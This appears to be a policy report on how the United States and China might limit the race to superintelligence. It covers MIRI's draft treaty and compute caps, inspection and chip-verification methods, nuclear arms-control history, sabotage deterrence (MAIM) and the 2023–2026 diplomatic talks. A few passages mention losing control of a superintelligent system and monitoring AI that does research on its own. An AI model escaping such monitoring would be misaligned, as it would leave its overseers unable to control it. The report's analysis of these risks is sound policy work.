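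### The MIRI draft

The draft limits how many calculations developers may use in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists.

| Kind of training | Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | More than 10²³ | Banned |
| Either kind, up to those limits | More than 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
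| Either kind | Less than 10²² | No oversight |

The upper limit is about the same as the one MAGIC's designers chose in 2023. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as many calculations as this limit allows. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025, but developers could not change them much.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a data centre that its government had declared to the coalition. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small company could do modest work unobserved, but breaking the ban would be slow. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre,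 and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, although they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Each year, better methods have cut the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability to about a third. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it secretly in a week. The draft therefore restricts work on better general training methods, on training spread across distant computers and on better AI chips, but not research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the same hundredfold drop would take more than 17 years.

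An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but either country could veto its decisions. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then send inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, call for sanctions or make the government give up chips. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions," which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres.

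This procedure has a serious flaw because the council needs consensus to order an inspection or find a violation, so the United States and China could each block action against itself. The draft takes these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A similar rule would work badly in a council of two, but the agreement could give each country a fixed number of inspections that the other had no right to refuse.

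### An atomic energy agency for AI

Other proposals would let the most advanced development continue under supervision. They are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't use it to make weapons. In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether each government enforced them on its own companies. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. He thinks chips are a good means of control because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good covered by a similar arrangement has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

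In 2024, Belfield expected these institutions to take years or decades to build. China may be less tempted by the promise of chips now that its companies are choosing Huawei's chips over American ones. Two countries could also pass every safety inspection and still race each other to superintelligence, so such an agency would do little to reduce the fear of domination unless its standards included a cap.

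The IAEA is also an awkward model for the superpowers because it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles with their own inspectors under separate treaties. MIRI's draft combines the two approaches, with a technical body that would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing while each also ran its own checks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one, which is probably more useful than asking whether to copy the whole agency.

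A cruder limit would need less inspection. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, since satellites can detect such large buildings. Each country could already check much of the other's compliance without its help. But the cap would not restrict existing data centres, and it would tend to preserve the American lead in compute. Each new gigawatt would also provide more computing power as chips improved.

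### What can inspectors check, and when?

Two reports from July 2025 examine how countries could verify more precise rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Those five years start only when governments begin working seriously on the problem, so verification isn't necessarily any closer now than it was in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six kinds of check that could back each other up. The main sources share contributors. Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI draft and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports.

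| Task | What works now | What needs development | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Sales records and checks at a few suppliers | Secure tracking features in the chips | Two to five years, plus time to replace or refit old chips |
| Finding data centres | Satellites, electricity records and visits, for large sites | Better ways to find small clusters | Day 1 of an agreement for 10,000 H100s, day 100 for 100, and year 2 for 16 |
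| Guarding known chips | Fences and cameras | Joint monitoring of entrances | Less than two years |
| Checking what chips do | Permanent inspectors, or switching the chips off | Trusted monitoring devices and a neutral data centre | Perhaps months for the first devices, about five years for the whole system |
| Learning from people | Whistle-blower schemes, interviews and espionage | Protection against reprisals | Ready soonest, but of uncertain effectiveness |

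The estimate for guarding chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which rates joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible. The estimates for tracking chips and finding data centres come from the MIRI draft.

New chips are easier to count than existing ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new chips, though China would have to open its own factories as well. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and inspectors could not use suppliers' records to find where those chips are now.

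A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. An aluminium smelter uses about as much power and could serve as a disguise, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Finding a building also doesn't establish what is inside it. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips at Horinger was almost four times its lowest, so a government that relied on satellites could be wrong about a known site by tens of thousands of chips.

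Inspectors would also have to watch known sites continuously, because a data centre as large as Horinger could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three and a half hours at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips could prevent large-scale training while letting people use existing AI. Power meters could also help, because a site that uses much more electricity than its declared work requires is probably doing undeclared work.

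Detailed rules would require inspectors to examine a developer's code and models, which are exactly what it wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. A device in the data centre computes a short code from the data passing through it. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any change in the data would produce a different code.
2. The developer later sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
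3. The neutral centre recomputes the code. If it matches, the developer has supplied the real data.
4. Agreed programs test whether the work broke any rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether a rival had complied, and this kind would come close. Some leading chips can already produce such codes. Countries could also make separate devices in older factories that both sides could watch, then put them in the network cables. New features inside the most advanced chips would take longer and be harder to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. In each case, inspectors would need to know that the devices covered every chip and that nobody had tampered with them.

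### Inspectors, whistle-blowers and spies

Baker and colleagues describe six checks. Three depend on people: whistle-blower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The others depend on features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. Suppose each check had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project and their failures were independent. There would then be a 78 percent chance that at least one of the three that depend on people exposed the project, and a 95 percent chance that at least one of all six did. In practice, the failures may not be independent, because a government that chose loyal officers for a secret project would weaken whistle-blowing, interviews and espionage at once.

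Whistle-blowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person on a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 500 people would have a 92 percent chance of exposure that year, while a project of 50 would have only a 22 percent chance. AI that does research could let a government manage with the smaller team. Would-be informers also need somewhere to go, and the MIRI draft would have members offer them and their families asylum. That promise might not be enough in China, where the state could punish relatives who stayed behind.

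A secret programme can involve many people without any of them revealing it in time. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so an AI agreement with inspectors should detect violations more reliably.

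### Efficient algorithms and hidden computers

Small clusters are the hardest to find, but for now they are too slow to train the largest models. A thousand hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ calculations in 12 days, but 10²⁷ would take them about 32 years. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years the same chips could achieve in four months what takes 10²⁷ calculations today. An agreement could therefore become unreliable even if it began with enough inspectors and nobody built a secret data centre.

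Restrictions on research would slow progress but be harder to verify than restrictions on chips. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical researchers at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them. A few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice. A sudden discovery is also more dangerous than steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave developers about two years' worth of progress at once, and another advance like it could make the limits obsolete before the two countries agreed to lower them.

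A cap on training also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems do research on their own. If these systems can find better training methods, inspectors will have to watch what models do as well as how developers train them. The MIRI draft warns that such monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible as AI advances.

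### Who gives up what first?

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed the first plan to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own the world's uranium and operate every dangerous atomic plant. The committee did not want to rely on inspectors because it thought that if governments ran the plants themselves, rivalry between them would defeat any inspection. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would be warned and would still have plants on their own territory.

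Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, took a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working and then give them up, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. That would have disarmed the Americans before they could check what the Soviets were doing.

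Hatz's review gives two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty, while Boudreaux and colleagues say Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Still, the disagreement gave neither side a reason to slow down, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

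The MIRI draft tries to solve the problem by having both countries stop at once. But equal limits would take effect while the United States is ahead, so Chinese leaders could see the restrictions on better chip designs and manufacturing as a way to keep Huawei permanently behind Nvidia. In return, the draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another, which would end most American chip controls. Washington would then have to sell China the chips before it knew whether the inspections worked.

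Starting with small exchanges would make this less risky. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments could begin with a joint declaration and confidential reports on their largest data centres, then try out inspections before accepting the full limits. But going slowly would give a government planning to cheat more time to hide chips.

### What did nuclear inspections achieve?

Later agreements show that bitter rivals can let each other's inspectors in. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans watched the gates and X-rayed departing containers,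 which they could do without entering the workshops. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

This is encouraging for AI because the inspectors had to tell a permitted activity from a similar banned one without learning everything about it. But missiles are much easier to count than calculations, and both countries already had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate if the other cheated. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The United States and China do not yet agree on what a comparable balance in AI would look like.

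Inspectors have done worse with sites they didn't know about. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex. The agency later obtained wider rights to look for undeclared work in countries that agreed to them. In North Korea, its inspectors found discrepancies in 1992 in the government's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused them access to two suspected sites, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments failed to prevent the test despite 14 years' warning, and an AI agreement might give them only months.

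### What could other countries do?

A country that both superpowers trusted could host the neutral data centre and supply some of the inspectors. It would have to protect the building from American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which few small countries could do alone. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on sending their own inspectors too, but the third country's staff could help when the American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about what they had seen.

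Supplier countries have more direct power. The Netherlands could refuse to sell ASML's machines to anyone who rejected inspection, and South Korea could do the same with much of the memory that AI chips need. That threat would work better against the United States than against China, because the Dutch already refuse to sell China the most advanced machines, partly because of American pressure. Beijing would therefore have reason to doubt that these suppliers were neutral.

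Such countries could also act before the superpowers agreed. They could accept the limits, stop selling AI hardware to countries that didn't, and announce in advance which penalties would follow each further step towards superintelligence. The agreement could take effect only once its signatories made up, say, a fifth of the world's economy and population, so that the first to join weren't left exposed. A coalition like this would have the most influence early on, because a superpower that thought it was close to a decisive advantage might accept almost any temporary loss of trade. Many of the coalition's likely members also depend on American troops for protection, which could weaken its position.

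A "multi-sovereign" system would give several countries the physical means to halt dangerous work. Governments would put most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure sites under an international organisation, which would also coordinate AI development there. Members could watch the sites and help switch them off, and the organisation could cut off a member that broke the rules. In principle, no single government could use the chips to dominate everyone else, and nor could the organisation itself.

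The risk of an unjustified shutdown would depend heavily on how many countries had to agree to it. Suppose nine countries had switches and each independently had a 5 percent chance each year of using its switch by mistake or for political advantage. If one country could halt the work alone, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown in a year would be 37 percent. If any three had to agree, it would be less than 1 percent. But then a country that correctly saw a danger would have to persuade two others in time. Both superpowers would also have to put their chips where other countries could disable them, which requires more trust than the MIRI draft does.

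### How does the MIRI draft do on the five tests?

Each side could see much of what the other was doing, at least in large declared data centres. But the draft allows lighter inspections at sites important to national security, where each government would most expect the other to cheat. The superpowers could accept this only if they were confident that military sites held few AI chips.

The limits would prevent the United States from turning its lead into a superintelligence, but they wouldn't remove the lead. The United States would keep most of the world's chips and could run many more copies of existing models than China could. China could buy more chips to narrow the gap, but it would need the council's approval, and therefore Washington's consent, to get chip-making equipment. China would be safer than in an open race but still behind.

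The draft is weakest at protecting a country that held back. Suppose a rival's secret project needs 12 months to build a model that would give the rival a decisive advantage, and inspectors find the project after eight. The country that kept the agreement would have four months left, which is too little time to catch up if it starts where the secret project did. It would have to stop the project by sanctions, sabotage or force. Sanctions might be too slow, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival could start the war the agreement was meant to help prevent. Detecting the project earlier would help more than harsher penalties because it would leave more time to respond.

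A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A superpower that had decided to race would be very unlikely to comply. The United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty and left it six months after giving notice. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. Either would make it harder for a new president or party leader to abandon the agreement, but would also make the current leaders less willing to sign it.

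The coalition would have less power than MAGIC because it would not build the most capable AI. But it could inspect companies, restrict research and authorise attacks on countries outside it. The United States and China would control it together, and could amend the agreement for all members if both agreed. Other members could recommend changes, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

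## Can fear be reduced without a common institution?

Shared laboratories and verified limits can reduce fear between the United States and China only after the two governments have agreed on a great deal. Either government could act sooner, without the other's consent, by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, taking steps to look less dangerous, or trying to get far enough ahead to set the terms of a later agreement.

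### Threatening sabotage

The best-known threat of this kind is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the US national commission on AI, and Wang then ran Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it succeeds, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start the project.

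The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A state gains by striking first only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's means of retaliating. Suppose I = 1 and D = 100. If π is 90 percent, a prize worth more than about 12 justifies an attack. If π is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 910. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate against a successful winner at all. MAIM moves the threat to an earlier stage, when the loser can still carry it out.

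Sabotage would start small and escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down. A state might secretly spoil a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also want the two sides to discuss their red lines, avoid fortifying data centres so heavily that it looks like an escalation, and let each other verify what they are doing.

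MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out the conditions for a threat like this to work. It must be impossible to do what is forbidden without crossing the red line, and both sides must understand the line and be able to see when someone crosses it. The state making the threat needs the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened damage must outweigh what the other government would gain by crossing the line, and that government must care about the damage. MIRI doubts that MAIM meets most of these conditions.

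Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, and that companies can approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The line may also be close. Kokotajlo, in a discussion with Erdil hosted by Patel, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

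Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a country gives up very little by staying well away from an attack on the American power grid, whereas an AI company that stayed well away from automated research would give up one of the most valuable uses of its models.

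AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the sabotage.

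Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that has promised to attack is under more pressure to act on a mistaken report. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." If each side had a 3 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed the line that would trigger an attack, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years would be 46 percent.

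Even a correct warning might not be enough for one country to stop the other's AI development. Mazarr, of RAND, thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers can also restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. In simulation games, American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, but both continue more slowly.

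Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more vulnerable than this, because data centres are enormous and hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also think a delay would be useful, since a rival that continued despite repeated sabotage would reveal its intentions.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews both sides of the argument and estimates rough probabilities. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25 percent.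 But the same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is an alarming risk for a policy meant to prevent conflict.

MAIM also gives governments a reason to leave their laboratories open to cyberattack. Delaney notes that people who favour it might not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can see inside a project and disrupt it online have less reason to bomb it. But a weakness that lets a rival sabotage a project can often let it steal from the project too. Christiano, by contrast, told Patel that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the American laboratories could not risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

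MAIM relies on fear rather than removing it. In the earlier games, a credible threat of sabotage would lower the value of racing alone (UR), because the rival would probably destroy the project. It would also raise the value of being the only one to hold back (UN), because that country could still stop its rival. An institution with penalties and protection changes the same two payoffs. The threat requires no agreement, but sabotage carried out by mistake could start a war, while a mistake by an institution's inspectors need not.

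Beijing may also doubt that the threat would apply equally to both sides. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which promotes MAIM to American readers, describes it as designed partly "to maintain strategic advantage." A Chinese official could reasonably take this to mean the United States would stay ahead and sabotage anyone who caught up.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements, since wary rivals would not accept limits that nobody could enforce. MIRI's draft treaty also keeps military strikes as a last resort, so the two sides disagree more about when to threaten force than about whether to use it. MIRI would set the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large data centres, which outsiders can see.

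### Becoming harder to dominate

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and then make themselves hard to defeat by protecting power grids and computer networks, keeping up in AI research, and preserving enough means of retaliation to deter any attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States focus on withstanding whatever happens on the way to AGI rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

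Much like missile submarines in Jervis's account, this could make one country safer without making the other less safe. It would reduce fear directly, without depending on trust. But Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, giving no one a sudden chance to dominate. If Kokotajlo is right about the pace, countries will have little time to prepare. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI equipment to protect it from attack. Hidden data centres would make a limit on training very hard to verify, and they would look much like preparations for a secret race.

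### Costly signals and small steps

A government can also try to change what its rival believes about its aims. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, explains that a friendly gesture is convincing if a peaceful state would make it but an aggressive one would not. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. An army needs river-crossing units much more for invasion than for defense.

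The payoffs used earlier show why it matters what a country gives up to reassure its rival. Suppose a country would otherwise be in a mutual race, worth 2 to it, and a gesture would persuade its rival to hold back. A peaceful country would then hold back too and get 5, a gain of 3. A greedy one would race alone and get 6, a gain of 4. If the gesture wastes 2 units of money or effort, both kinds of country will make it, and the rival learns nothing. A gesture that wastes 3.5 units is even worse, because only the greedy country will make it. But if the gesture gives up something useful mainly for domination, so that the peaceful country loses 1 and the greedy one loses 5, only the peaceful country will make it.

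Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach the same conclusion about AI and decisive advantages. A state that intends to dominate others gains more from avoiding an early attack than a restrained state does, so it will readily accept a fixed loss to look harmless. Patell and Guest would prefer penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its word. Even these may be too small, since superintelligence could make a country so rich and powerful that today's penalties would hardly matter to it.

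They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would then try to destroy their government. The chance of all three is 12.5 percent. If American gestures cut only the last figure, to 20 percent, the chance of all three falls to 5 percent. That might be enough to prevent a desperate act, even without proof of American intentions.

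Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way to begin reducing tension when trust is very low. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he advised a government to announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule whatever the rival says, and invite the rival to respond in kind. The step should be easy to check and should leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival exploits the gesture, the government resists and tries again later.

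President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both superpowers, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The United States and China cannot yet detect each other's secret AI training runs as easily.

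There are several steps that Washington or Beijing could take alone.

| Step | Why it might reassure the rival | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety tests | The rival learns which dangers developers have found | A strong result could reveal a lead and provoke a sprint |
| Disclose the sites of large data centres | The rival has fewer hidden projects to imagine | A saboteur gets a list of targets |
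| Accept visits from foreign experts | Visitors can question staff and see precautions | They might learn valuable secrets |
| Let leading researchers travel freely | Scientists on both sides can talk directly | Some might leak information or not come back |
| Ease a trade restriction | The government gives up some power to hold its rival back | The rival might use the goods to race |
| Train AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments | The government gives up a tool of domination | It could secretly reverse the training, so the rival might not believe it |
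| Keep chips in a third country | The host could seize them if the owner attacked anyone | The host might seize them without good reason |

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two countries exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased models can do, as groundwork for later verification. One government could begin by releasing a little information without waiting for the other. Publishing test results or locations gives up little, so it is a good opening step in Osgood's sense but a weak signal in Kydd's. Moving chips abroad would be far more convincing, and the owner could still use them remotely in peacetime. But Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that Washington would agree to this today, and a country with superintelligence might take the chips back by force.

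They also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, so that a president could not easily turn a new AI weapon on another country. The law would need to be worded to cover attacks by autonomous systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. One failed bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Tighter rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

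In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) defines confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They do not restrain development or change the balance of power. They are therefore much easier to start and to abandon than an institution.

A country can offer some reassurance while giving up almost nothing. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, and Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. According to Patel's summary of their discussion on 27 November 2026, they still agreed that Americans should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require some kind of global treaty. This advice is easy to follow in speeches, since insulting China does not make the United States safer. It is harder to apply to the chip controls, which antagonise China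 but also slow its AI progress.

### Winning first and negotiating later

Many Americans would rather get well ahead and offer China terms afterwards. Amodei's coalition of democracies is one version of this plan. The best argument for it is that a country with a comfortable lead can stop to make its systems safe, whereas a country with a rival just behind it cannot. The leader would not have to trust the rival, and a rival with no hope of catching up would have good reason to accept reasonable terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, mention the further argument that researchers may need very advanced models to learn how to control such models, so the country in front might also do the best safety research.

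Some historical evidence supports this. In 1983 the United States began to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks, but the two countries signed a missile treaty in 1987. However, the Soviet Union kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not leave it defenseless. And in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union still did not accept the Baruch Plan.

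In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, the journalist Robert Wright and the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, object that nobody has said what the offer to China would be, or even whether the Chinese government would survive it. Labenz had just taken part in a war game set in 2027 in which the United States and China went to war, although the AI systems were fairly benign. He calls the plan extremely risky but admits he has no good alternative.

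The plan's main weakness is that China could see the attempt to get far enough ahead to dictate terms, and would fear it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. The attempt could even defeat its purpose if it made the two sides more hostile. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model with full information, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 while raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 percent.

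The plan also faces the commitment problem, because once the United States had a decisive lead, it would have little need to keep its word. It would have to make its offer early and include something it could not easily take back, such as chips in a country it does not control. China would also want someone other than Washington to decide whether the United States had kept its promises, and the two governments would then be designing a common institution.

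## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far, and has it built trust?

The United States and China share no institution for AI, but their officials have discussed the technology's dangers since 2023. By early December 2026 they had agreed on some general principles, a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," intended or not, that many of these risks cross borders, and that countries should deal with them together. The declaration didn't limit anyone's AI or let anyone inspect it, which made it easy to sign. Even so, the agreement didn't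 last. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused to.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a senior diplomat for North America led the Chinese one. The two governments issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

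Biden and Xi reached one precise understanding, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China to do the same. But neither country was known to want AI to launch its missiles, so neither gave up anything it valued. Nor could either check that the other was complying. In Kydd's terms this is a weak signal, because a government that meant to dominate its rival would have agreed just as readily.

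### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House presented the May summit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and included a general promise of "strategic stability" between the two countries.

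AI became a formal subject again in September, during trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, pressed for an incident channel at the talks. Trade negotiators meet more often than the diplomats and security officials who handled AI in Geneva, which may keep the conversation going. But they are also used to trading concessions, so either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety during a tariff dispute.

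At the end of the visit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each list, and the two are nearly identical.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
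| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, never uses the term. The difference matters because the American government applies the term to all AI. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" literally might expect Washington to report only accidents involving machines far more capable than people, which nobody has built.

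AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." The memorandum and the AI channel might overlap, since an AI system that attacked a military network would concern both, but neither text explains how they relate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

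Officials on both sides soon made clear that they wanted the dialogue to stay limited. Washington was afraid that it would grow into an international institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control," as Stan reported. Beijing did not want the dialogue to replace the United Nations. When a reporter there asked whether it would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

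### What would the incident channel do?

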